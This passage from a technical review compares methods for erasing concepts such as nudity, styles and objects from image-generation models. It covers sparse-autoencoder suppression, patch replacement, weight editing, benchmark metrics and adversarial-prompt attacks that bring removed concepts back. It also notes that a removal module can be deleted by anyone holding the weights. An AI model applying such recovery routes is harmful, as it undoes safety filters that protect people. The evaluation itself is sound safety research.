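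With SAEmnesia's features, replacing marked patches with random unmarked ones gave a UA of 77.8%, while using the nearest unmarked ones gave only 59.5%, even though nearby patches should match their surroundings better. Cassano and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of random copies. Another possible reason is that the nearest patches lie just outside the mask, where traces of the object are most likely to remain.

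### What replacement improves

The artifact rate fell for all four SAEs. The table shows each score with feature suppression and then with PER, using padding of 1:

| SAE | UA | IRA | CRA | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% → 85.4% | 85.6% → 81.1% | 74.1% → 86.6% | 57.0% → 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% → 91.4% | 91.4% → 91.9% | 88.5% → 98.0% | 49.8% → 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% → 94.0% | 96.1% → 96.1% | 95.6% → 95.9% | 43.1% → 22.5% |
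| SDXL Turbo | 13.9% → 14.4% | 85.6% → 86.1% | not measured | 61.0% → 8.0% |

When PER uses SAeUron's and SAEmnesia's features, it removes slightly less of the target than the original methods do but preserves styles much better. FID for pictures of retained objects also improved, falling from 50.6 to 34.9 with SAeUron's features and from 40.8 to 33.4 with SAEmnesia's. This supports the claim that these features work better for detecting concepts than for controlling them.

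Some of the improvement may come from keeping the reconstruction residual, which Cassano and colleagues describe SAeUron as discarding. If PER leaves unmarked patches unchanged, it keeps the residual in those patches, which would help retained concepts even if the negative multipliers did no harm.

In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's pictures with PER's on 47 pairs and gave 1,183 valid judgments. They preferred PER in 885 and SAEmnesia in 42, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, PER won 95.5% of the judgments. SAEmnesia got more votes than PER on only two pairs, both with architecture as the target. The published 95% confidence interval, 93.9% to 96.6%, matches a calculation that treats all 927 non-tied judgments as independent. Because those judgments cover only 47 pairs, the real uncertainty is greater, but not nearly enough to change which method people preferred overall.

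Among the ties, people called both pictures bad 231 times, which is nearly a fifth of all judgments, and both good only 25 times.

### Where replacement falls short

PER requires choosing a padding value instead of searching for a multiplier, but one value can work for every object. With SAeUron's features and no padding, UA was only 49.1%, but IRA and CRA were 95.6% and 98.0%. Padding of 1 raised UA to 85.4% but lowered IRA and CRA, as the table shows. With SAEmnesia's features, increasing the padding from 1 to 2 raised UA by another 2.6 points but lowered IRA by 6.8 points. G-SAE's features hardly needed padding, since UA was 93.3% without it. They may cover more of each object, which would leave less for padding to cover.

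Without padding, most replacements happen late in generation. The feature map is noisy in the early steps, so the detected patches are few and scattered, and they cluster around the object only as it takes shape. By then the early steps have set the layout. Padding adds patches at every stage, which partly makes up for weak detection at the start.

The benefit also varies between objects. Artifacts fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and they stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object, having seen similar variation with SAEmnesia's features. PER still depends on finding the right features, because it doesn't change any part of the object that those features miss.

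PER has mixed results for nudity. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's detections rose from 18 to 21 with SAeUron's features and fell from 47 to 27 with SAEmnesia's single feature. SAEmnesia's artifact rate fell from 98% to 39.7%, so about two in five pictures were still damaged.

On SDXL Turbo, PER lowered the artifact rate to 8%, but UA stayed near 14%, so about six in seven pictures still showed the target object. The UnlearnCanvas classifiers weren't made for this generator, so the scores are imprecise, but classifier error is unlikely to explain such a low UA.

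### Damaged pictures that count as successful removals

A ruined picture can raise UA because the object classifier has to assign one of 20 labels, even to a grey blob. If it chose at random, it would pick the target for one ruined picture in 20, and the other 95% would count as successes. Cywiński and Deja observed nearly random predictions when SAeUron removed an object and nothing replaced it, so a clean, empty background can get the same score as a ruined picture.

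Combining UA with the artifact rate limits how much of the apparent success can be real. SAeUron's UA for objects was 87.2% in Cassano and colleagues' tests, but 57% of its pictures had artifacts. At most 43% can be both clean and free of the target. At least 30% must be, because even if every damaged picture counted as a removal, the remaining 30 points of UA would have to come from clean ones. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other methods, assuming that both rates describe pictures prompted for the removed object:

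| SAE | Clean removals with suppression | Clean removals with PER |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 30–43% | 69–84% |
| SAEmnesia | 45–50% | 76–85% |
| G-SAE | 35–57% | 72–78% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0–14% | 6–14% |

SAEmnesia's UA of 94.7% thus corresponds to clean removal in about half of the pictures. If the people's artifact rate of 90.7% applied to all of its pictures, the share of clean removals would be below 10%.

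However, damage doesn't always raise UA. It inflates the score most when it hides the object. With suppression on SDXL Turbo, 61% of the pictures had artifacts but only 14% counted as removals, so at least 47% must have had artifacts and still been recognisable as the target.

Cassano and colleagues suggest averaging the share of clean pictures with UA, IRA and CRA, so that damage would lower a method's score. But an unedited model can outscore an edited one on such an average. They list the unedited SDXL Turbo with a UA of 0% and an IRA of 100%, and 99% of its pictures were clean. Its average would be 66.3%, higher than the 64.2% they report for PER on the same generator. Counting pictures that are both clean and free of the target would avoid this, because an unedited model would score zero.

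Methods that change the model's weights can also score well on removal while damaging the pictures. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) reports tests on a model that generates faces, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. ESD and SalUn often removed features such as eyeglasses and fringes as well as the paper's own method, or better. But their FID for these two features was above 275, compared with 17.8 for the original model, which indicates badly degraded pictures.

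*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) applies a stricter standard by comparing unlearned models with a model whose training data never included the target style. When asked for Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, this reference model still draws in a consistent style, but a different one. The unlearned models reached a UA of 98–100% on these styles, yet by the paper's distance measure, unlearning could move them further from the reference model. A UA near 100% therefore doesn't mean that a model behaves as if it had never learned the style.

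### Would milder suppression avoid the damage?

The artifact tests cover objects and nudity but not styles, which SAeUron removes well. With a multiplier of only −1, it reaches 95.8% UA, 99.1% IRA and 99.4% CRA on styles, and Cassano and colleagues measured a style FID of only 1.26 when they ran it themselves. Cywiński and Deja can therefore reasonably argue that SAE features aren't always poor controls.

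Cywiński and Deja can also cite SAeUron's overall FID of 62.15 on UnlearnCanvas, the fourth best of the ten methods they compare. The scores range from 54.21 for CA, a fine-tuning method, to 182.01 for UCE, a closed-form edit. But SAeUron's figure combines styles and objects. In the test by Cassano and colleagues, the combined FID was 62.69, the average of 1.26 for styles and 124.11 for objects. If Cywiński and Deja's figure splits in a similar way, it averages an excellent result for styles with a poor one for objects. The competing methods may have similar gaps between styles and objects.

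With nudity removed, SAeUron's FID on ordinary COCO captions was 14.37, close to the base model's 14.04. This shows that harmless pictures remain largely intact, but the score doesn't cover pictures in which the method suppresses nudity. SAEmnesia had a similar FID of 14.72 on the captions, even though 98% of its pictures in the nudity test had artifacts.

When a prompt asks for the removed concept, whether damage to the rest of the picture matters depends on the purpose. A service that wants to block requests for nudity might accept a blank picture, though it could achieve much the same by withholding the image. Someone who asks for a horse in a meadow from a model that has had horses removed would presumably still want the meadow.

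It is unclear whether removing objects damages pictures because suppression is the wrong kind of edit or because object features are so incomplete that they need strong multipliers. SAEmnesia's multipliers average −6.6 compared with SAeUron's −21.25, yet its artifact rate is only 7 points lower. This seems to suggest that milder suppression helps little, but SAEmnesia's training makes the assigned features more active, and the rule multiplies by that activity, so its suppression may not be much milder. SAEParate would be a better test because most of its multipliers were much milder. If its pictures also had many artifacts, strong multipliers could hardly be the main cause.

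A simpler control would be to insert SAeUron's SAE without suppressing any features, then count the artifacts with and without the residual. The base model's 2% was measured with no SAE, so we can't tell from it how much of the 57% comes from imperfect reconstruction.

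## How do feature-based methods compare with changing the weights?

Most of SAeUron's competitors date from 2023 and 2024. They change the model's weights once, so nothing has to intervene during generation.

### How the main rivals work

ESD, from 2023, fine-tunes the model to move away from the target. A frozen copy of the base model predicts the noise with the target prompt and with an empty one, and the edited model learns to give this answer to the target prompt:

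$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

The training target is the usual guidance formula with a negative weight. If the words "Van Gogh" raise one number in the prediction from 1.0 to 1.4, the edited model learns to output 0.6 when $\eta = 1$. The objective has no term that protects other concepts.

SalUn (2024) trains only the weights that most affect a forgetting loss, so that the target prompt gets the noise prediction of a different concept. A second loss term preserves the other concepts. EraseDiff (2024) treats forgetting and retention as two linked optimisation problems, and uses updates meant to worsen the model's predictions for the target but not for everything else.

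UCE is a closed-form edit. Each cross-attention block multiplies every token's vector by two matrices. One helps to decide which patches the token influences, and the other determines what it contributes to them. UCE recalculates both so that the target's vector $\mathbf{c}$ gives the output that a harmless guide concept $\mathbf{c}^*$, such as "art", gave before. As Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write it, the new matrix $W$ minimises

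$$\sum_{\mathbf{c}\,\in\,E}\lVert W\mathbf{c} - W^{o}\mathbf{c}^*\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{\mathbf{c}\,\in\,P}\lVert W\mathbf{c} - W^{o}\mathbf{c}\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\lVert W - W^{o}\rVert^2$$

where $W^{o}$ is the original matrix, $E$ holds the targets and $P$ holds a list of concepts to preserve. With one target and an empty list, the solution changes the output for any vector $\mathbf{e}$ as follows:

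$$W\mathbf{e} = W^{o}\mathbf{e} + \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{e}}{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2 + \lambda_2}\;W^{o}(\mathbf{c}^* - \mathbf{c})$$

If $\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2 = 9$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the fraction is 0.9 for the target, so its output moves 90% of the way to the guide's. For another painter whose vector has a dot product of 6 with the target's, the fraction is 0.6, so the edit unintentionally shifts that painter's output two-thirds as far as the target's. The list of preserved concepts counteracts this only for the concepts it includes.

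### Styles and objects

Cywiński and Deja compare SAeUron with nine other methods on UnlearnCanvas. These are their results for the four described above:

| Method | Styles: UA | Styles: IRA | Styles: CRA | Objects: UA | Objects: IRA | Objects: CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
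| EraseDiff | 92.42% | 73.91% | 98.93% | 86.67% | 94.03% | 48.48% |
| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 47.71% | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% |
| SAeUron | 95.80% | 99.10% | 99.40% | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% |

SAeUron is the best choice for styles. ESD and UCE are slightly better at removal, but ESD harms about one in five pictures of other styles and UCE harms two in five. For objects, SalUn beats SAeUron on all three measures. SAeUron still has the highest average over all six measures, 94.03% against SalUn's 92.43%, because its lead on styles is larger than SalUn's lead on objects. That average is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for removing objects.

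SAeUron did not match SalUn on both removal and retention in either the published run or the rerun by Cassano and colleagues. In the published run, it kept other objects almost as well as SalUn but scored 8 points lower on removal. In the rerun, it removed as much as SalUn but lost 11 more points of IRA and 25 more of CRA.

Fine-tuning also has an advantage that the table doesn't show. It starts after a removal request, so nobody has to anticipate the style. SAeUron's SAEs, by contrast, were trained on all the benchmark's styles beforehand, and SAeUron does far worse than SalUn on styles left out of that training.

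Newer SAE methods now roughly match SalUn on objects. SalUn averages 94.28% over the three object measures, while SAEParate reached 95.12% and patch replacement with G-SAE's features reached 95.33%, according to Cassano and colleagues. Both SAE methods remove more than SalUn but damage styles more. Both also need labels in advance, and patch replacement left artifacts in more than a fifth of the pictures. No one has run the same artifact check on SalUn, so we can't say which method gives the most removals without artifacts.

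Cywiński and Deja point out that both approaches have trouble with similar concepts, such as cats and dogs. With an SAE, researchers can at least look for the cause, and they found that the feature the two animals share is involved in drawing heads.

### Nudity and other unsafe content

The methods rank differently for nudity. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts, and two measures of quality on ordinary COCO captions. The third column counts only female breasts, genitals and buttocks, because NudeNet's total also includes feet, armpits, bellies and male chests.

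| Method | All detections | Breasts (F), genitals, buttocks | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 743 | 320 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| UCE | 182 | 51 | 30.85 | 14.07 |
| ESD (better of two variants) | 123 | 34 | 30.21 | 15.10 |
| MACE | 111 | 25 | 29.41 | 13.42 |
| CPE | 40 | 11 | 31.19 | 13.89 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28 | 2 | 28.14 | 17.18 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | 30.89 | 14.37 |

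SAeUron has the lowest total number of detections. AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes against prompts designed to defeat the removal, is next with 28, but most of these are feet and armpits. On the body parts that people usually mean by nudity, AdvUnlearn leaves 2 detections and SAeUron leaves 8. (The published counts for AdvUnlearn add up to 23, not 28, but even if the missing five were all for those body parts, it would have 7.) On harmless prompts, however, AdvUnlearn's pictures match the text less well and its FID is three points worse than the base model's. SAeUron removes nearly as much nudity with little damage of that kind.

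Cywiński and Deja added two nudity prompts to this SAE's training set and used the same prompts to select its features, which also helped SAeUron. This is reasonable when the target is known, but it makes the result weak evidence of how well the method would handle unsafe content that nobody had anticipated.

I2P also covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, shocking images and illegal activity. When Cywiński and Deja tested these, SAeUron hardly worked. A classifier called Q16 flagged 46.9% of the base model's pictures as inappropriate, and 44.6% of SAeUron's. The figure was 33.5% for UCE, 31.1% for one variant of ESD, and 26.4% for Receler, which trains small eraser modules. For hate, harassment and violence, SAeUron's rates were slightly higher than the base model's.

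Cywiński and Deja attribute this to SAeUron's general difficulty with abstract concepts. A weight update needs only a prompt that expresses the concept, not a part of the picture to suppress, so "harassment" is no harder to specify than "dog". For abstract concepts, changing the weights is currently a much better option.

### Several removals

When removal requests arrive one after another, an operator has to keep all the earlier removals in force. Each round of fine-tuning starts from a model that previous rounds have already altered, so the damage can accumulate. SAeUron leaves the weights unchanged and adds the new concept's features to the list of those it suppresses.

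Cywiński and Deja tested this by removing six styles one after another: Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon, Cold Warm, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh. After each removal, they measured UA over all the styles removed so far, and the average of IRA and CRA. Retention fell markedly for the competing methods as the removals added up, while SAeUron kept both scores high. SAeUron also kept UA, IRA and CRA at 95% or more when it removed 49 styles at once, but Cywiński and Deja give no results for other methods on that test.

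I don't expect the same for objects, and the evidence is against it. The object features overlap, and in the test by Kim and colleagues, SAeUron's retention had collapsed by the fifth object. Adding features to the list is easy, but the edits still change the same activations.

### Memory, storage and time

| Method | GPU memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 30.8 GB | 4.0 GB |
| EraseDiff | 27.8 GB | 4.0 GB |
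| ESD | 17.8 GB | 4.3 GB |
| UCE | 5.1 GB | 1.7 GB |
| SAeUron | 2.8 GB | 0.2 GB |

These figures from Cywiński and Deja favour SAeUron, particularly when one keeps a separate version of the model for each removed concept. For the benchmark's 70 styles and objects, SalUn's versions would take up 280 GB, while SAeUron uses the same two SAEs for all 70.

The table leaves out the activations used to train the SAE. At two bytes per number, these take up 33 MB per image, or 33 GB for a thousand images. Cywiński and Deja list this storage as a limitation for large datasets.

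Whether fine-tuning or training SAEs takes less time depends on the number of removal requests. Novello and Tonello needed 17 minutes to remove a style with CA, another fine-tuning method, though they used a faster graphics card and a larger image generator. At that rate, an operator could fine-tune about 300 times in the 87 hours that SAeUron's two main SAEs took to train. Cywiński and Deja also trained small SAEs on at most 1,000 images, and with these the total time for removing styles was shorter than for most competing methods. SAE training can therefore take much less time, but the scores in the tables above come from the large SAEs.

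SAeUron adds 1.92% to the time needed to generate each picture, including harmless ones, while a model with edited weights runs at its original speed. If a picture takes five seconds, the delay is about a tenth of a second, and after about 10,600 pictures these delays total the 17 minutes that fine-tuning would have taken. For a busy service, the added time may matter more than the training time, although 2% is small.

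### Anyone who has the weights can delete the module

A user who runs SAeUron on their own computer can remove the SAE and get the base model back. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge this and restrict the method to situations where users have no direct access to the model. Novello and Tonello raise the same objection to SAE modules in general and to small add-on adapters.

On a hosted service, users only send prompts and receive pictures, so they can't remove the separate module. Keeping it separate also lets the operator switch a removal on for one customer and off for another, or undo a removal that turned out badly, without storing a second model.

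If a company publishes its weights, a module that suppresses a concept gives almost no protection against a user who wants the concept back, because the user can turn the module off. Edited weights have no module to turn off, but they help only if the user can't download the original weights, and the original Stable Diffusion models have been publicly available for years. Editing the weights makes the most sense for a new model, before its first release. Even then, the edit may leave traces of the concept that further training can revive.

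### SPACE

Closed-form edits such as UCE are fast but work poorly on larger generators. The two sets of matrices that UCE edits have about 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Novello and Tonello found that UCE barely removed Van Gogh's style from SDXL. A CLIP classifier, which matches pictures to text labels, still recognised the style in 86% of pictures, down from 100%.

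Their own method, SPACE, adds a penalty to UCE's objective, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in $W$. This pushes weights to exactly zero. There is no longer a one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations up to 1,000 times. It takes a small step that improves UCE's objective, and then shrinks every weight:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{sgn}(w)\,\max(|w| - \alpha,\ 0)$$

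With $\alpha = 0.02$, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.03 and a weight of −0.015 becomes 0. At the end, 80% to 90% of the weights in these matrices are zero. The whole procedure takes less than two minutes and 8 GB of GPU memory. Storing the edited matrices takes 188 MB instead of 630 MB. One of SAeUron's SAEs takes about 188 MB too, but it adds to the size of the model, whereas SPACE reduces it.

Novello and Tonello checked that the zeros are responsible for the erasure. Without the penalty, the same number of repetitions left Van Gogh's style in place. Strengthening UCE's own erasure term spoiled the pictures before it removed the style. They argue that UCE spreads tiny changes over the entire matrix, while SPACE concentrates the edit on a few important weights.

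I find this explanation incomplete, because the penalty applies to the weights themselves and not to how far they have moved from their original values. SPACE therefore deletes most of the connections that carry text into the picture, including those for other concepts. The results for retained styles fit this less flattering account. These are the shares of pictures in which the classifier recognised each style after the removal of Van Gogh:

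| Style | SDXL | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (target) | 100% | 86% | 72% |
| Picasso | 100% | 98% | 58% |
| Warhol | 98% | 96% | 74% |
| Monet | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Watercolour | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Hokusai | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The edit damaged Picasso's style more than the style it was meant to remove. Novello and Tonello describe SPACE as having the best trade-off between erasure and preservation, but that is hard to accept for this result. The damage is also difficult to predict, since Picasso was still recognised in 92% of pictures when they removed Van Gogh and Monet together.

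SPACE looks better on nudity. On 142 I2P prompts, SDXL produced 61 pictures with exposed body parts. UCE reduced that to 37 and SPACE to 16. SharedSAE left one on a set of the same size, but its effect on picture quality is unknown. On Juggernaut-XL, an SDXL variant, a stronger penalty in SPACE cut the number of such pictures from 48 to 19 but nearly tripled a measure of how much harmless pictures differed from the original model's.

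### PEAK: features as a guide for changing the weights

*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses an SAE to find the concept and supervise a change in the weights, then discards the SAE. The finished model has no added module that someone could delete, and it generates images at its original speed.

Jiang and colleagues' SAE sits at the same blocks as SAeUron's but is much smaller. It has 1,280 features, the same as the number of dimensions in the activations, and 32 features are active on each patch. The training prompts were COCO captions, templates for objects and styles, and some prompts from I2P. Jiang and colleagues describe these I2P prompts as a separate split from the test prompts, but they report testing on 4,703 prompts, which is the size of the whole I2P collection, so it is unclear how the two can be entirely separate.

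#### Stage one: finding the features

For nudity, the language model GPT-5.5 wrote 100 pairs of prompts that are nearly identical except for the target. In one pair, both prompts ask for the same photo of a woman, but only one says she is naked. The shared content activates the same features in both prompts, which avoids the problem of a water feature scoring highly for jellyfish.

Each feature $f$ gets one score on the target prompts and another on the matched ones:

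$$S_f = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_{t,f}\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f \in \mathcal{T}_t]\Big)$$

Here $Z_{t,f}$ is the feature's average strength at timestep $t$, and $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the list of the strongest features at that step. The first factor is the feature's overall strength, and the second is the fraction of steps at which it is on the list. For example, a feature with an average strength of 2.0 that is on the list at 40 of 50 steps scores 1.6, while one with an average of 4.0 that is on the list at 5 steps scores 0.4.

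PEAK selects a feature if its score is above a high percentile on the target prompts but not on the matched prompts. This excludes a feature for women's faces, which scores high on both sets of prompts. Unlike SAeUron, PEAK uses the same set of features for all timesteps. For nudity, it used seven features.

Jiang and colleagues tested what the features do by setting them to zero during generation, without changing any weights. Their effects are partly specific:

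| Features set to zero | Armpits | Bellies | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The breast features also reduced the other two categories by more than half, so the labels are a little too specific. In the last row, switching off six features removed nearly all the detections in these categories, whereas SAeUron used 205 features and applied a negative multiplier to them. Perhaps a small SAE learns broader features, or the matched prompts select better ones. Nobody has tested which explanation is right, but the result suggests that suppression doesn't always need a large negative multiplier. There are no measurements of picture quality for this experiment.

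#### Stage two: training the model

PEAK copies the U-Net and trains the copy for 100 steps, using the original as a reference. In each step, the original starts from noise and denoises it one to eight times with a target prompt, so that training uses states that occur when the model draws the concept. Both networks then process the partly denoised grid, and the frozen SAE encodes their activations.

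The first loss term pushes the selected features towards zero in the copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \text{average of } (z^{\text{new}}_f)^2 \text{ over patches and selected features}$$

The second term keeps all the other features at their original strengths:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}} = \text{average of } (z^{\text{new}}_f - z^{\text{old}}_f)^2 \text{ over patches and other features}$$

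The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$, with $\lambda = 0.02$. Suppose a patch has two selected features with strengths of 3 and 1. Then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$ is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and it falls to 0.125 if training lowers the strengths to 0.5 and 0. If the same training changes a hair feature from 2.0 to 1.5, that adds 0.25 to the sum in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$.

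That sum is divided by the number of other features (1,273 for nudity) and multiplied by 0.02. A given squared change therefore counts about 9,000 times as much in a selected feature as in any other. Even this weak protection is necessary. Without it, NudeNet found no nudity, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.63 to 16.64.

Jiang and colleagues change only the weights of the cross-attention layers, which left 6 detections on I2P. Training the rest of the U-Net instead left 18, and training everything left 14. They criticise text-encoder methods for breaking the link between words and a concept without erasing the visual concept. But their own best setting changes the layers through which words influence the image, so it may largely do the same thing.

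#### Results

| Method | Detections on I2P | CLIP score | KID × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 582 | 26.63 | – |
| UCE | 138 | 26.32 | 0.0377 |
| ESD | 70 | 25.64 | 0.0602 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21 | 23.96 | 0.0563 |
| ReCARE | 7 | 25.53 | 0.2096 |
| STEREO | 6 | 25.16 | 0.2919 |
| PEAK | 6 | 26.46 | 0.0000 |

KID (kernel inception distance), like FID, measures how much two sets of pictures differ, and lower is better. STEREO and ReCARE, two recent methods that change the weights, remove nudity as thoroughly as PEAK, but PEAK's harmless pictures stay much closer to the base model's.

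The comparison includes no other SAE method, not even SAeUron, the obvious baseline. The base model's count also differs from the 743 in the earlier table, so the raw counts aren't comparable, and it is safer to compare the share of the base model's detections that each method leaves. UCE leaves 24% in both studies and AdvUnlearn leaves 4% in both, so the two tests seem about equally hard. PEAK leaves 1% and SAeUron 2%, which I would call a tie, especially as PEAK's count moved between 6 and 10 with small changes in $\lambda$.

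A control with seven randomly chosen features left 619 detections, more than the base model produced, so which features are chosen matters. The scoring formula matters less, because choosing by strength alone left 8 detections and choosing by frequency alone left 9.

On other targets, PEAK does well but isn't far ahead. After it removed Snoopy, a CLIP classifier identified him 0% of the time and other characters 94.84% of the time, compared with 0.38% and 95.13% for UCE. For Van Gogh, PEAK left the style recognisable in 13.67% of pictures, close to UCE's 14.00%, but it preserved other styles better, at 81.58% against 73.25%. TraSCE, which steers generation without changing the weights, reduced Van Gogh to 1.00% but also reduced other styles to 57.17%.

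PEAK could also remove Mario, who was absent from the SAE's training prompts, and could remove Snoopy and Hello Kitty together. The only results for SDXL and FLUX are sample pictures. PEAK has not yet been tested on UnlearnCanvas or on a long series of requests, where SAeUron is strongest. Each new request to PEAK needs another short round of training.

#### How persistent is it?

Jiang and colleagues use "persistent" to mean that specially designed prompts can't bring the concept back. Across three kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 96.52% for the base model to 5.63% with their method.

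These attacks all work through the prompt, but Jiang and colleagues' argument against SAeUron concerns a user who has the weights and can delete the module. The same user could try to undo PEAK's edit by training the model on a few hundred nude photographs, but they didn't test this.

Such a test would also be useful because the first loss term only requires that a fixed SAE no longer detects the concept. Training could satisfy this partly by moving the concept into directions that the SAE doesn't capture. The clean pictures show that training must have done more than this for nudity. But reattaching the SAE afterwards and finding that it doesn't detect the concept wouldn't prove that the concept is gone.

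## Can a prompt bring the removed concept back?

An adversarial prompt is worded, usually with the help of a computer search, to make an unlearned model produce the target concept. The prompts in UnlearnCanvas and I2P were not written for this purpose. SAeUron resists adversarial prompts well when the target is a style or nudity. The published figures for objects are much worse, and researchers disagree about whether the objects really come back.

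### What an attack test measures

The usual test starts with prompts for the target concept. An attack changes their wording based on how the unlearned model responds, and succeeds if a detector or classifier finds the target in a generated image. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts for which this happens. For UnlearnCanvas objects, researchers instead report unlearning accuracy (UA) before and after the attack, and a drop in UA is bad for the method.

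One successful attack shows that the model can still produce the concept, provided the detector is right. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the concept is gone, since a longer or better search might have succeeded. Even a low attack success rate (ASR) can matter on a service where people can keep trying. At an ASR of 1.4%, someone who attacks with 50 different prompts has about an even chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

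Attacks also differ in the access they need. A black-box attack requires only sending prompts and viewing the images, which any customer can do. A white-box attack uses the model's internal computations to guide the search. Most of the published results for SAE methods come from UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack designed for unlearned diffusion models.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes two realistic situations: the adversary has either black-box access to a hosted service or all the weights of a published model. A white-box test of SAeUron fits neither neatly, because it requires the weights, and anyone who has them can detach the SAE instead of searching for a prompt that gets around it.

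The test is still useful as a worst case for the hosted service. Stable Diffusion and SAeUron's SAEs are both public, so an outsider could study a copy of a service that used them. Prompts that work on the copy might also work on the service, depending on how closely the two match.

### Styles and nudity

For styles, Cywiński and Deja report that UnlearnDiffAtk barely lowered SAeUron's UA but greatly lowered that of competing methods. This is impressive for such a mild edit. The attack probably had little effect because most of the style passes through up.1.2, where the SAE sits, regardless of how the prompt is worded.

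For nudity, they used 143 prompts that make the base model produce nude pictures. These are the success rates with the original prompts and after the attack had reworded them:

| Method | What it changes | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | U-Net activations | 0.00% | 1.40% |
| EraseDiff | Weights, by fine-tuning | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| SHS | Weights, by fine-tuning | 0.00% | 7.04% |
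| SalUn | Weights, by fine-tuning | 1.41% | 11.27% |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights, by fine-tuning | 7.75% | 21.13% |
| MACE | Attention weights and added modules | 9.10% | 74.57% |
| RECE | Weights, by closed-form editing | 13.38% | 75.42% |
| ESD | Weights, by fine-tuning | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| UCE | Weights, by closed-form editing | 21.83% | 79.58% |
| SAFREE | Text embedding | 26.06% | 85.59% |
| SPM | Added modules | 54.93% | 91.55% |
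| FMN | Attention weights, by fine-tuning | 88.03% | 97.89% |

SAeUron has the lowest rate at 1.40%, but EraseDiff's is only slightly higher at 2.11%. With about 140 prompts, the difference is two successes versus three. Two successes in 143 would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

Cywiński and Deja criticize fine-tuning for leaving a concept masked and easy to recover. This criticism fits ESD, but not EraseDiff, SHS or SalUn. AdvUnlearn does worse than those three despite its adversarial training. Whether a method edits weights or activations is therefore a poor predictor of how well it prevents recovery.

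Results on ordinary prompts don't reliably predict how well a method resists attack either. MACE and AdvUnlearn perform almost equally well before the attack, at 9.10% and 7.75%, but afterwards MACE fails on three prompts in four and AdvUnlearn on one in five.

These rates don't measure picture quality, and a model that produces poor pictures will seldom produce recognisable nudity. On UnlearnCanvas, SHS had an FID of 119.34 and EraseDiff 81.42, compared with 62.15 for SAeUron, so some of the two fine-tuning methods' resistance to attack may come from general damage to the model. SAeUron's resistance could also be partly due to damage if its suppression ruins pictures in which nudity starts to appear, as SAEmnesia's did. Counting artifacts in the attacked pictures would show how many of SAeUron's 141 failed attacks still produced a usable image.

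### Objects

The same attack is far more successful when the target is an object. Cassano and colleagues ran it against SAeUron and SAEmnesia, and their later paper added patch replacement with a padding of 1. The last column is the fall in UA as a share of the original UA:

| Method | UA before | UA after | Share of removals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% | 59% |
| Patch replacement with SAeUron's features | 84.6% | 28.3% | 67% |
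| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% | 41% |
| Patch replacement with SAEmnesia's features | 91.1% | 56.2% | 38% |

The later paper repeats the SAeUron and SAEmnesia figures to the decimal, so the two papers amount to one measurement of those methods.

Cassano and colleagues compare the methods by how many points UA falls under the attack. By that standard patch replacement improves SAEmnesia, since the drop shrinks from 40.1 points to 34.9. But this measure favors methods that remove less to begin with, because they have less UA to lose. Patch replacement starts 6.5 points lower and still ends slightly below SAEmnesia, so calling it more robust overstates the result. A padding of 2 doesn't help, as UA falls from 93.2% to 54.6%. With SAeUron's features, patch replacement does worse than suppression on both the drop in UA and UA after the attack.

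Patch replacement avoids the extreme activations that negative multipliers cause, but it uses the same features to find the object. If the attack exploited abnormal activations, replacing patches should have helped both SAEs. It is more likely that some attacked prompts produce the object without sufficiently activating the selected features, so neither method edits the right places.

SAEmnesia is more robust than SAeUron by these figures, and its abstract states that the method "remains robust to adversarial attacks". But few people would call a filter robust if it failed as often as SAEmnesia did after the attack, when the classifier recognised the target in 42.5% of the pictures, up from 2.4% before it.

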